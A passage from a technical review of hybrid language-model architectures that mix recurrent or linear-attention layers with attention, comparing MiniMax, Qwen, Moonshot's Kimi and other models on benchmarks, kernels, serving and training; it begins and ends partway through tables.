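| Pre-training | RULER CWE, 128,000 tokens | the same | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Pre-training | MTOB, into English | translation using a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
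| Pre-training | MTOB, from English | the same | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning | IFBench | following instructions | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning | XBench-ds | searching for information | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning | τ²-Bench, retail | customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Fine-tuning | τ²-Bench, telecom | customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 54.7 | 50.2 |
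| Fine-tuning | GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 75.3 | 72.7 |

A laboratory that looked only at averages could easily have adopted this hybrid. The two models score the same on MMLU and MATH combined. After fine-tuning, the hybrid is slightly ahead on the average of five general tests, 61.3 to 60.9, and about one point behind on the average of all 12 tests, 51.0 to 52.1. A laboratory might accept that loss for attention that needs much less compute. But on single tests, the hybrid's results range from 5.2 points better to 11.5 points worse, and two versions of the same customer-service benchmark are among the two largest gains and losses. MiniMax found that the serious losses came on texts longer than 32,000 tokens. Texts that long are common when a model works as an agent, because it takes many steps with tools and keeps the whole record in its prompt.

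Some of the smaller differences probably mean nothing. On GAIA-103, an agent test, the scores of 53.4 and 51.5 differ by only two correct answers out of 103 (55 and 53).

The comparison is also weak evidence about recurrent layers, because a sliding window discards everything outside it, while a recurrent layer keeps a compressed version. In MiniMax's earlier tests of three-billion-parameter models for MiniMax-Text-01, the lightning hybrid scored 98.0 at finding planted facts and the best sliding-window hybrid scored 57.9. The M2 hybrids also began as transformers. Sun explained that many of the attention patterns that span a whole text form early in pre-training, and that continued training can hardly change them. A model trained as a hybrid from the start might have done better.

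### Evaluation at scale

Sun called evaluation the real bottleneck, ahead of layer design. Part of the difficulty is that detecting small differences between models takes many tasks. If two models each solve about half the tasks in a benchmark, and their runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$ for $n$ tasks. For a difference of two percentage points to equal two standard errors, the benchmark needs about 5,000 tasks. If an agent uses 100,000 tokens on each task, that is 500 million tokens per model. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, but the laboratory must repeat the evaluation for every kind of task and every candidate design.

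A laboratory has to train a large model to find weaknesses that appear only at that scale, so larger benchmarks don't help. Sun noted that architectures respond differently to different data and optimisers, so an experiment's result might also reverse a month later when the data has changed.

By 2026 this problem was only partly solved. In the M2 comparison, the hybrid's weakness showed up during pre-training on RULER and MTOB, though not on MMLU, so a laboratory can now detect poor long-range retrieval with fairly little compute. Performance on multi-hop reasoning and agent work remains harder to predict. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* still described the link between substitute tests and real performance as fragile.

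### Kernels and the hardware lottery

Whether a design's theoretical savings appear in practice depends largely on the quality of its kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a processor. Sun wrote that many linear designs are limited by memory traffic even in training, which leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. In early 2025 no open-source framework could handle MiniMax's combination of lightning attention, softmax attention and mixture of experts at the required scale, so the company rewrote its training and serving software.

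One problem was spreading a long text over several processors. In the existing method, each processor waited for the state from the one before it. Because the state of linear attention is a sum, MiniMax could have every processor compute the running sum for its own stretch of text, share the result with the others, and add up the sums from earlier stretches. MiniMax reported that at about a million tokens, attention would take 95% of the combined attention and feed-forward time if the model used softmax attention, and less than 12% if it used lightning attention.

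In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win over better ones because it suits the hardware and software of its time. Her main example was neural networks, whose basic algorithms existed by the 1980s but which became dominant only after researchers ran them on graphics processors. The same argument would imply that recurrent layers lost because chips and kernels were better suited to softmax attention.

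Recurrent layers run on the same graphics processors as attention, though, and good kernels arrived once large laboratories wanted them. Alibaba had already adopted Gated DeltaNet for its Qwen models when Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashQLA*, sped it up. The delta rule makes the state harder to split than a plain sum, but the state at the end of a stretch of text still depends on the state at its start in a simple way:

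$$S_{\text{end}}=\tilde S+M\,S_{\text{start}}$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the result of starting the stretch from an empty state, and the matrix $M$ describes how the stretch fades and overwrites old contents. Each processor can compute both for its own stretch without waiting for the others, and a quick correction then gives the true starting states. This preparation takes about as much work as the main computation. In an earlier program, it took 50.8% of the forward pass for a million tokens on eight processors.

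Lin and colleagues avoided most of that work by exploiting how quickly many heads forget. In the largest Qwen3.8 model, about 81% of the recurrent heads reduce old contents to less than 1/22,000 of their strength within 8,000 tokens. For those heads, the program needs to process only the last part of the previous stretch. The new kernels ran the forward pass 1.7 to 3.1 times faster than the standard open-source library on one processor, and up to 4.8 times faster on eight. Most recurrent heads in these models also seem to hold fairly recent information, leaving long-range recall to a minority of heads and the attention layers.

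Google's TPUs are a harder test, because they multiply matrices in 256 × 256 blocks and are slower at everything else. On the TPU v7x, matrix throughput is about 128 times vector throughput, compared with about 15 times on an Nvidia H100. Amirkhanyan and Cheng (2026), in *Systolic Linear Attention*, found that heads with 128-dimensional keys leave half of each block empty, and that Kimi Delta Attention's separate decay rate for each key entry requires slow vector work. Merging the steps into one kernel made the layer only 3% faster, so they changed its mathematics. They gave keys 256 entries, had several value heads share one key head and one write strength, and replaced the 256 separate decay rates with four.

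The redesigned layer was 1.4 to 2.4 times faster than the faster of two open-source versions of Kimi Delta Attention, and whole models trained 4 to 21% faster. At 12.5 billion parameters, the two designs reached nearly equal perplexity after training on the same text, 15.58 and 15.60. But a laboratory that uses TPUs had to adopt and test a different layer to get this speed.

Softmax attention wasn't fully optimized for TPUs either. In *FlyWheel*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured two existing softmax kernels on the TPU v6e at 18 to 53% and 35 to 73% of the speed the hardware should allow. Their own kernels ran softmax attention up to 1.8 times faster than the better of the two, and Gated DeltaNet up to 3.6 times faster than its existing kernel in prefill. When they served Qwen3.8-27B on texts of 512,000 tokens, prefill for the whole model was about 1.5 times faster.

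Hardware has therefore had more influence on which recurrent designs survived than on whether any could. Mamba-2 replaced Mamba's scan with chunks because graphics processors multiply matrices well, and Google's engineers reshaped Kimi's layer for a similar reason. Early adopters did spend money and effort because fast kernels came late. However, MiniMax spent both, obtained fast kernels and abandoned the design anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the view that missing kernels kept the transformer in place.

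### Serving

Sun named three unsolved problems in running linear attention for users: storing the state in low precision, prefix caching and speculative decoding. All three seemed solvable to him. LMSYS (2025), the group behind the SGLang serving software, repeated the list a few days later and called speculative decoding "an open and unsolved problem".

Serving software often stores numbers in 16 or 8 bits to save memory and data movement. A KV cache tolerates this fairly well, because each key and value is written once and a rounding error stays with its token. A recurrent layer rewrites its state at every token, so errors accumulate. If a state keeps 99.9% of its contents at each step, it still carries rounding errors from roughly the last thousand tokens. If those errors are random, their total is about 22 times the size of a single error.

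By late 2026 engineers could manage precision inside the kernels. Bao and colleagues ran a sensitive step of Gated DeltaNet in 16 bits with comparable benchmark accuracy, while Amirkhanyan and Cheng kept the same step in 32 bits, which lengthened each training step by 4.0 to 7.7%. Neither result shows that the stored state can safely be cut to 8 bits. Shrinking the state matters less than shrinking a KV cache, because the state is already small. The 80 recurrent layers described earlier would need 336 megabytes at 32 bits, about as much as Llama 3 70B's KV cache for 1,000 tokens.

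Prefix caching saves work when requests begin with the same text. In a conversation, the user's software usually resends the whole exchange at every turn. A server that has kept the KV cache from the previous turn needs to process only the new words, and if the user has edited an earlier message, it can keep the cache up to that point and discard the rest. A recurrent state can't be cut back this way because it mixes all the tokens read so far, so the server must save copies at useful points and restart from one of them. In the 80-layer example, one copy at the end of each turn takes little memory, but copies closer together than 512 tokens would take more memory than a cache like Llama 3 70B's.

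MiniMax had prefix caching working for MiniMax-Text-01. Most requests with a cached beginning had fewer than 256 new tokens, but the kernel padded each one to 256, so the engineers added smaller block sizes of 32, 64 and 128. They also ran requests with one new token on a separate kernel, so these no longer waited behind longer ones. In one example with 20 requests, this cut the delay from 100 to 50 milliseconds. A large company could therefore solve the problem for itself in early 2025, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* still listed the lack of built-in support as a drawback in 2026. It is less clear how well general serving software now handles caching for hybrids.

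In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. If each of three drafted tokens has an independent 80% chance of being right, the main model accepts all three only 51% of the time. With a KV cache, the software deletes the entries for rejected tokens. A recurrent state combines all the tokens processed so far, so the software can't delete the rejected ones and must restore an earlier copy of the state, then process the accepted tokens again.

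In principle, the chunk method for the delta rule offers a more efficient way to handle drafted tokens. Without decay, each drafted token adds its own term to the starting state, and no term depends on later tokens. The software could keep the terms separate until it knows how many tokens to accept, then add only those. Production systems may not do this efficiently, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* still called the integration unclear. Even with full attention, M2's drafting modules speed up a service only if the serving software supports them, as Raschka pointed out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

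### Retuning and reinforcement learning

A training recipe that works for a transformer may fail for a hybrid. When M1's developers lengthened the training texts too quickly, the gradients exploded. They attributed this to the different decay rates of lightning attention's layers, saying that early layers focus on nearby text and that their parameters did not keep up with changes in the later layers. Lengthening the texts in four stages, from 32,000 tokens to a million, reduced the problem.

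The optimiser needed new settings too. AdamW, a standard optimisation algorithm, moves each parameter by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of its gradient, $v$ a running average of the squared gradient and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Most of M1's gradients in reinforcement learning were smaller than $10^{-14}$. With a common default of $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-14}$ produces about a millionth of the normal step, so the parameter hardly moves. MiniMax set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$, which restores about 91% of it. It is uncertain whether recurrent layers caused the tiny gradients.

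Another problem stopped reinforcement learning from working. One program generates the model's answers and another computes the gradients, and each token should get the same probability in both. In M1 the two programs' probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9, and the reward did not rise. The engineers traced the error, layer by layer, to very large numbers in the output head, the matrix that turns each token's final vector into word probabilities. Computing that layer in 32 bits raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise.

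Smaller models with softmax attention did not have this problem, which Sun linked to the numerical behaviour of lightning attention. But M1 also differed from those models in its size and its use of experts, and every language model has an output head. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar mismatch between training and generation, and a case in which low-precision numbers made a mixture-of-experts model select different experts. Recurrence may therefore be only part of the cause.

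MiniMax also replaced its reinforcement-learning algorithm. The usual one protects against sudden changes by ignoring a token once its probability has risen too far since the model wrote the answer. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark the start of a self-correction, are rare at first and soon hit this limit. The problem was worse in the hybrid, which failed to develop long reasoning. The new algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight of such tokens but still uses them in training. On a Qwen transformer with 32 billion parameters, it matched a competing algorithm in half the training steps, so the work MiniMax did for its hybrid was useful for transformers as well.

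MiniMax's final reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 processors and would have cost $534,700 in rent. That figure excludes the failed runs and the engineers' time, which may have cost more. Later adopters can avoid some of these costs because MiniMax published its fixes, and Verma's manual of July 2026 devotes a part to training Alibaba's Qwen3.5 hybrid.

New faults still turn up. Amirkhanyan and Cheng trained a 12.5-billion-parameter model with Kimi Delta Attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and found that about 1% of the key channels learned to forget almost nothing. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the model scored 50.3% on HotpotQA, a multi-hop question set. Limiting how long those channels could retain information raised the score to 75.4% without retraining. A weakness that looks like a limit of the architecture can therefore be a fault in a few gates, and a laboratory cannot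 easily tell which it is from the score alone.

### How practitioners replied

Some engineers building hybrids thought readers had drawn too strong a conclusion from M2. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, pointed out that MiniMax had said efficient attention was not yet ready to beat full attention in a production system, not that it could not work. He agreed about the practical difficulties. His own team had lost time to recurrent kernels that failed to compile and to serving software that lacked chunked prefill, prefix caching or speculative decoding.

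Scholak also argued that the savings disappear once a server caches prefixes. Caching does remove much of the prefill saving, because the server no longer reprocesses the old text. But a full-attention model must still store the cache and read it for every new token, so the alternatives keep their advantage in memory and decoding.

Scholak thought full attention was a sensible choice for a single long answer. A method called Delethink trains a model to reason in stretches of 8,000 tokens and to delete all but the last part of each stretch, which keeps the cache from growing. M2 can't use this method across a conversation because the model performs worse without the reasoning from earlier turns. Scholak expected hybrids to win in conversations, where the text keeps growing.

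Scholak recommended using a search to choose which layers keep full attention, as NVIDIA did for Jet-Nemotron. A 36-layer model with 3 full-attention, 7 sliding-window and 26 linear layers can be arranged in about 30.5 billion ways, and a search over a shared network finds a good arrangement without training each one separately. The resulting Jet-Nemotron model decoded 21 times faster than Qwen3-1.7B at 64,000 tokens and beat it on standard benchmarks, though at four billion parameters it was more than twice as large. Scholak acknowledged that M2 was 57 times larger than Jet-Nemotron and that nobody had published such a search at M2's scale.

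Scholak's criticism rests partly on a misreading. He wrote that MiniMax had converted a full-attention model to lightning attention and lost quality, but the conversion Sun described used sliding windows. This matters because that failed conversion was the only one with published scores, and it did not involve recurrence. The day after Scholak's post, Moonshot released a hybrid with recurrent layers, and Alibaba also kept to that design. MiniMax instead used sparse attention in its next large model, M3.

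## Hybrid models that large laboratories did adopt

AI21 and NVIDIA had been releasing hybrids for more than a year when MiniMax returned to full attention in October 2025. Alibaba, IBM, Ant Group and Moonshot released theirs that September and October. In July 2026 Moonshot published a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in which three-quarters of the token-mixing layers are recurrent. Most of these companies publish layer counts, and a few publish comparisons with full attention.

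### From Jamba to Kimi K3

The Israeli company AI21 released Jamba in March 2024 and presented it as the first production-grade model based on Mamba. It has 52 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. A version with 398 billion parameters followed in August. The NVIDIA hybrid of June 2024 that beat a transformer on all 12 standard tests had 56 layers, half of them feed-forward. Of the 28 layers that mix tokens, four, or one in seven, used attention.

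NVIDIA kept that share of attention layers in the smaller of its two Nemotron-H models, released in April 2025. The larger, with 56 billion parameters, has 10 attention layers among 64. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family also uses Mamba-2 hybrids. In March 2025, Tencent combined Mamba and attention layers in its reasoning model Hunyuan-T1, which it called the first ultra-large model of its kind. IBM's Granite 4.0, from October 2025, has nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer.

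Alibaba settled on a larger share of attention, with one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the September 2025 announcement of an 80-billion-parameter model, reports that GDN worked better than Mamba-2 or sliding windows in the company's experiments, and that the 3:1 mixture consistently beat either kind of layer alone. Alibaba used the same ratio throughout Qwen3.5 in 2026. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists 10 attention layers out of 40 in the 35-billion-parameter version, 12 out of 48 at 122 billion and 15 out of 60 at 397 billion.

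Moonshot first tried the three-to-one ratio in Kimi Linear, a model of 48 billion parameters released on 30 October 2025, with Kimi Delta Attention in the recurrent layers. The model card for its successor, Kimi K3, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. It also lists 93 token-mixing layers, of which 69 are recurrent and 24 use latent attention. These counts fit 23 groups of three recurrent layers and one attention layer, plus one extra attention layer. Kimi Linear also has an extra attention layer at the end.

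In November 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that the model keeps all 69 recurrent layers and replaces the 24 latent-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each query reads at most 2,048 earlier positions. At least two other developers have adopted Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka describes GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a hybrid of that layer with latent and sparse attention, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that combines it with full attention in a three-to-one ratio.

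| Released | Model | Developer | Parameters in billions (active) | Recurrent layer | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Jamba | AI21 | 52 (12) | Mamba | 1 in 8 |
| June 2024 | research hybrid | NVIDIA | 8 (all) | Mamba-2 | 4 of 28 |
| January 2025 | MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax | 456 (45.9) | lightning attention | 10 of 80 |
| April 2025 | Nemotron-H | NVIDIA | 56 (all) | Mamba-2 | 10 of 64 |
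| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 80 (3) | GDN | 1 in 4 |
| October 2025 | Granite 4.0 H-Small | IBM | 32 (9) | Mamba-2 | 1 in 10 |
| October 2025 | Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | Ant Group | 104 (7.4) | lightning attention | 4 of 32 |
| October 2025 | Kimi Linear | Moonshot | 48 (3) | Kimi Delta Attention | about 1 in 4 |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5, largest | Alibaba | 397 (17) | GDN | 15 of 60 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2,800 (104) | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 |
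| 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 125 (6) | GDN | 1 in 4, sparse |

K3 is the strongest evidence that hybrids work at the scale where MiniMax had run into problems. Its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) ranked it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models tested. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, K3 scored 74.7, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.7 and Claude Fable 5 70.0. On BrowseComp, which asks an agent to find obscure facts online, K3 scored 91.2 when the software condensed the record of its work after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when it kept the whole record, up to a million tokens. A model that lost track of long texts would have lost more by keeping the whole record. But Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and nobody has trained a full-attention K3 for comparison.

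Serving K3 required new software, so Moonshot wrote prefix caching for the model's recurrent layers and contributed the code to vLLM, a widely used serving program. The company reports that on its own service, more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache.

### Qwen's three-way comparison

To compare designs, the Qwen Team trained three versions of a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion parameters, three billion of them active. It trained each version on 400 billion tokens in passages of about 4,000 tokens, then on 80 billion in passages of about 32,000. The first version used full attention in every layer. In the second, three of every four layers used a 128-token sliding window, and in the third, three of every four used GDN.

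| Benchmark | Task | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | GDN hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
| BBH | reasoning puzzles | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
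| MMMLU | exam questions in many languages | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| EvalPlus | programming | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| MultiPL-E | programming in many languages | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| Average | | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The GDN hybrid outscores full attention on eight of nine benchmarks and by 3.94 points on average. Some of the individual leads are small enough to be chance. On GSM8K, for example, it leads by 1.9 points, but the test has 1,319 problems, so at scores near 76% the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.7 points. Its leads of more than seven points on the two multilingual tests are less likely to be chance.

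In the sliding-window hybrid, 21 of the 28 layers can't attend to anything more than 128 tokens back, yet it beat full attention by 1.28 points. About a third of the GDN hybrid's lead therefore appeared without any recurrence. Layers with a narrower job may be easier to train, or the full-attention version may have needed different settings. All nine benchmarks use fairly short texts, so they don't test whether the hybrid is as good at finding a detail in a long document. Qwen's team cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of each improvement.

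### Moonshot's and Ant Group's comparisons

In *Kimi Linear* (October 2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported the first linear-attention hybrid to beat full attention in several kinds of fair comparison. They trained three 48-billion-parameter models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens: one with latent attention throughout, a GDN hybrid, and Kimi Linear. The table gives unweighted averages of the published scores.

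| Tests | Latent attention | GDN hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tests after pre-training | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| 12 tests after fine-tuning | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| 8 long-text tests, 128,000 tokens | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear trailed full attention on two of the 12 tests after fine-tuning and on three of the eight with long texts, so the abstract overstates the result in describing a sizeable lead "across all evaluated tasks". Its largest gains over full attention on long texts were on MRCR, where a model must pick one of several similar items (29.6 against 22.6), and on RepoQA, a test of questions about code (68.5 against 63.0). In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Kimi Linear's accuracy rose faster than the full-attention model's with identical settings, whereas MiniMax had needed a new algorithm for its hybrid.

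One part of the comparison favored the baseline. When Moonshot's researchers fitted curves of loss against computing budget for five model sizes, they tuned the full-attention models carefully and gave the hybrids the same settings without further tuning.

Kimi Linear's lead on long texts also depends on how its attention layers handle token positions. Transformers usually mark each token's position by rotating its queries and keys, a method called RoPE. Kimi Linear omits RoPE from its attention layers because the recurrent layers already record order. When the researchers put RoPE back, the average score on long texts fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below full attention. Qwen's team also tried omitting RoPE and saw little difference in pre-training, but after fine-tuning, the version without it was much more likely to generate text endlessly, so Qwen kept RoPE.

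The two companies also disagree about GDN. Six benchmarks appear in both sets of results, and the table gives the change in score when a GDN hybrid replaces full attention.

| Benchmark | Qwen, 480 billion tokens | Moonshot, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | +5.2 | +0.7 |
| MATH | +4.6 | −0.6 |
| GSM8K | +1.9 | −2.0 |
| BBH | +4.9 | −1.0 |
| EvalPlus | −1.3 | +3.6 |

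The direction of the change differs on four of the six, and the average change is 3.2 points for Qwen and 0.2 for Moonshot. Longer training may shrink the advantage, as MiniMax's fitted curves suggested. The models also differ in their type of attention and training data. The GDN hybrid's lead over full attention seems to depend heavily on these conditions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives independent support for Moonshot's layer, Kimi Delta Attention. In tests with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing GDN with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

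Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay, used an older recurrent layer, lightning attention with a fixed rate of forgetting. In *Every Attention Matters*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of training loss against computing budget and found that a hybrid with equal numbers of recurrent and attention layers had a lower loss than full attention at every budget they tried. Seven recurrent layers for each attention layer did well at large budgets. They chose that ratio for their 104-billion-parameter model and four to one for their 16-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 32 token-mixing layers and the smaller one 20, so each has four attention layers.

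Han and colleagues also found that results were very sensitive to how fast each head forgets. Changing the schedule of these rates across heads lowered the training loss by about 0.04. In Moonshot's ratio experiment, described below, the best hybrid and full attention differed by only about 0.02 in validation loss. One badly chosen setting can therefore hide or reverse a difference between architectures, a reason to distrust any single comparison, including one that a hybrid loses.

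### The limits of developers' own ablations

The best public evidence on hybrids comes from ablations by Qwen and Moonshot, experiments that change one component and keep the rest fixed, but both companies sell the models that the evidence supports. A laboratory that finds its hybrid worse than full attention will usually abandon it without publishing the result. Only MiniMax has described such a failure in detail, so successes are probably overrepresented in the public record.

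The small size of the tested models also limits what the comparisons show about K3. Both companies compared models with three billion active parameters, while K3 has 104 billion. MiniMax noticed its hybrid's deficit in multi-hop reasoning only in larger models. K3's results make a severe deficit of that kind unlikely in Moonshot's design, but extra training or better data could have made up for a mild one in the final scores.

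As far as the published results show, each comparison also included only one full training run per architecture. Scores vary slightly between runs of the same design with different random starting values, and the size of that variation is unknown here. Qwen's experiments give a rough idea of how much other settings affect scores. In a later test with the same model size and benchmarks, Qwen's baseline averaged 50.91 after 560 billion tokens, about three points below the GDN hybrid's score in the earlier test after 480 billion. The two experiments probably differed in several settings, so we can compare scores only within each one.

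### Separating recurrence from other changes

Laboratories usually introduce recurrent layers together with other improvements and report only the combined gain. Alibaba reported that training Qwen3-Next took 9.3% of the compute used for Qwen3-32B, a transformer without mixture-of-experts layers, and that Qwen3-Next did better on most benchmarks. But Qwen3-Next has a tenth of the active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens from a 36-trillion-token corpus. If Qwen3-32B was trained on the whole corpus, these two differences alone would cut the arithmetic to about 4%. The 9.3% figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of recurrence.

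The same goes for the reported speed. At 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next processed prompts nearly seven times as fast as Qwen3-32B, but at that length most of the computation is in the feed-forward parts. Mamba-3's designers found GDN slower than attention at processing prompts. Recurrence probably contributes more to Alibaba's tenfold gain at lengths above 32,000 tokens, but the announcement doesn't separate the two causes.

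With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the effect of the token-mixing layers is easier to separate from that of other changes, because its predecessor was already a GDN hybrid. The new model had a third of the active parameters and trained on a third of the tokens, so its training took about a ninth of the arithmetic. It still scored higher than its predecessor on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. The token-mixing layers can't explain this gain in efficiency, because three in every four are GDN layers in both models.

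Much of the gain may come from a change to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Qwen's team widened it from one vector to four and added a gate that selects what each layer reads. In models with 25 billion parameters, this raised the average on the same nine benchmarks by 3.75 points, from 50.91 to 54.66, which is almost as large as the 3.94-point gain from replacing three-quarters of the attention layers. The change to the residual stream does not require recurrence. The model also has a large table of embeddings for short word sequences and a new optimiser.

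*Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, credits Kimi Delta Attention, a new residual design, sparser experts, and better data and training with making the model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. The experiment that set the ratio of recurrent to attention layers in Kimi Linear allows a rough estimate of Kimi Delta Attention's contribution. Moonshot's researchers trained five small models with 16 token-mixing layers on equal computing budgets, changing only this ratio. The last column below estimates how much more computing each design would need to match the best one, using the slope of MiniMax's full-attention curve, on which loss is proportional to the computing budget to the power −0.0798.

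| Recurrent to attention | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 (full attention) | 9.45 | 5.77 | 16% |
| 1:1 | 9.29 | 5.66 | 1% |
| 3:1 | 9.23 | 5.65 | none |
| 7:1 | 9.23 | 5.70 | 7% |
| 15:1 | 9.34 | 5.82 | 24% |

For example, perplexities of 5.65 and 5.77 correspond to losses of 1.732 and 1.753. The ratio of the losses is 1.0121, and $1.0121^{1/0.0798}$ is about 1.16. The estimate is rough because the slope comes from another company's models and data. If it holds for K3, recurrence accounts for a factor of about 1.16 and everything else for about 2.2. Recurrent layers would then be worth having for quality alone, but they would explain only a small part of K3's improvement over K2. Their larger benefit is in memory and speed on long texts.

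### Why about one layer in four keeps attention

Perplexity gives little reason to prefer one ratio of recurrent to attention layers over another. In Moonshot's experiment, every ratio from 1:1 to 7:1 was within 7% of the best, measured in compute. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tried ratios from 24:1 to 3:1 in models with 340 million parameters. On six ordinary multiple-choice and reading tests, GDN did best with no attention layers, and most other designs did best at 6:1. A laboratory that relied only on such tests would keep fewer attention layers than Alibaba and Moonshot do.

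Both companies cite long-range recall as the reason to keep more attention layers, and the distillation experiments with Qwen2.5 also supported this. But replacing three attention layers in four removes up to 75% of the cache and of the attention arithmetic, and replacing seven in eight would remove up to 87.5%. Going from one attention layer in four to one in eight thus saves only half of the remaining cache and arithmetic, and it also halves the number of layers where the model can look up earlier tokens.

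Dropping more attention layers now gains even less, since the remaining ones can use sparse attention. A plain three-to-one hybrid can compute attention over the whole prompt at most four times as fast as a transformer, however long the text, because a quarter of its layers still compare every pair of tokens. *Kimi Linear* reports that processing the prompt (prefill) was 2.3 times as fast as with full attention at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Decoding was up to six times as fast, which is possible because a smaller cache lets a processor serve more texts at once.

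In *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) measured how much the remaining attention layers slow hybrid models down. They restricted each attention layer in already trained hybrids to a recent window, the first 256 tokens, and the most relevant pages of the rest. An automatic search chose the sizes for each layer. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original on average across 21 long-text datasets. With 256,000 tokens in memory, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 decoded 2.23 times as fast, so its 12 attention layers must have taken up at least 55% of the original decoding time. This is consistent with the newest models from Alibaba and Moonshot, which keep attention in every fourth layer but make it sparse.

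The number of attention layers may matter more than their share of the total. In Moonshot's experiment, the 15:1 model had only one attention layer out of 16 and did worse than full attention. Ant Group's two models each have four attention layers, and K3 has 24. Multi-hop questions may need several attention layers, and a deeper model has more of them at the same ratio. Nobody has published an experiment that varies the number and the share separately in large models, so three to one is best seen as a convention that works, copied from one successful model to the next.

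### What the recurrent layers contribute

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recurrent layers in a hybrid carry information over long distances. They trained small models that alternated full attention with either sliding-window attention or one of three kinds of recurrent layer, including Mamba-2 and GDN. In the largest models tested this way, with 104 million parameters, they cut off each kind of layer in turn from anything more than about 2,000 tokens back. Cutting off the attention layers made the models much worse at predicting tokens that depend on distant text, but cutting off the recurrent layers had hardly any effect.

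In a second test they hid a fact in a long text and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to identify the fact. In the middle of the network, accuracy rose at nearly every attention layer but barely at the recurrent ones. The recurrent state could in principle hold the fact, but these models had learned to use attention for this instead. Most recurrent heads in Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model forget quickly, which is consistent with this result.

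Qiao and colleagues argue that the layers that need less compute mainly affect how quickly the attention layers learn to retrieve. Hybrids with a window of 2,048 tokens learned more slowly than those with a window of 128. A large window supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training does little to make the attention layers look further back. With enough training, all the designs performed about equally well on long texts.

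On ordinary text, however, the prediction loss of every hybrid in this study overlapped with that of full attention. This conflicts with Qwen's and Moonshot's finding that hybrids are better. The study's models have at most 477 million parameters without embeddings, its hybrids use a one-to-one ratio, and its training passages have 16,000 tokens, so it may miss an advantage that appears at scale. The advantage the companies reported could also come from the baseline each one chose.

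The most cautious reading is that recurrent layers handle nearby context, word order and recent associations, using much less memory than attention would, while attention layers do the exact lookups. In small experiments, recurrent layers are also better at tracking state. This may also help large hybrids, but no published ablation of one has tested it.

### Windows, sparse attention and the count in late 2026

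Other large developers have reduced the computation that attention requires without using recurrence. According to Batista and colleagues, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b uses full attention in 18 of its 36 layers and sliding-window attention in the rest. Google's open Gemma 4 models and Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer also combine the two. DeepSeek introduced the sparse attention that Moonshot later adopted, and MiniMax chose its own version for M3. None of these companies has published a full-scale ablation comparing its method with a recurrent hybrid, though Qwen has published one for sliding windows.

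| Design of most token-mixing layers | Developers and models |
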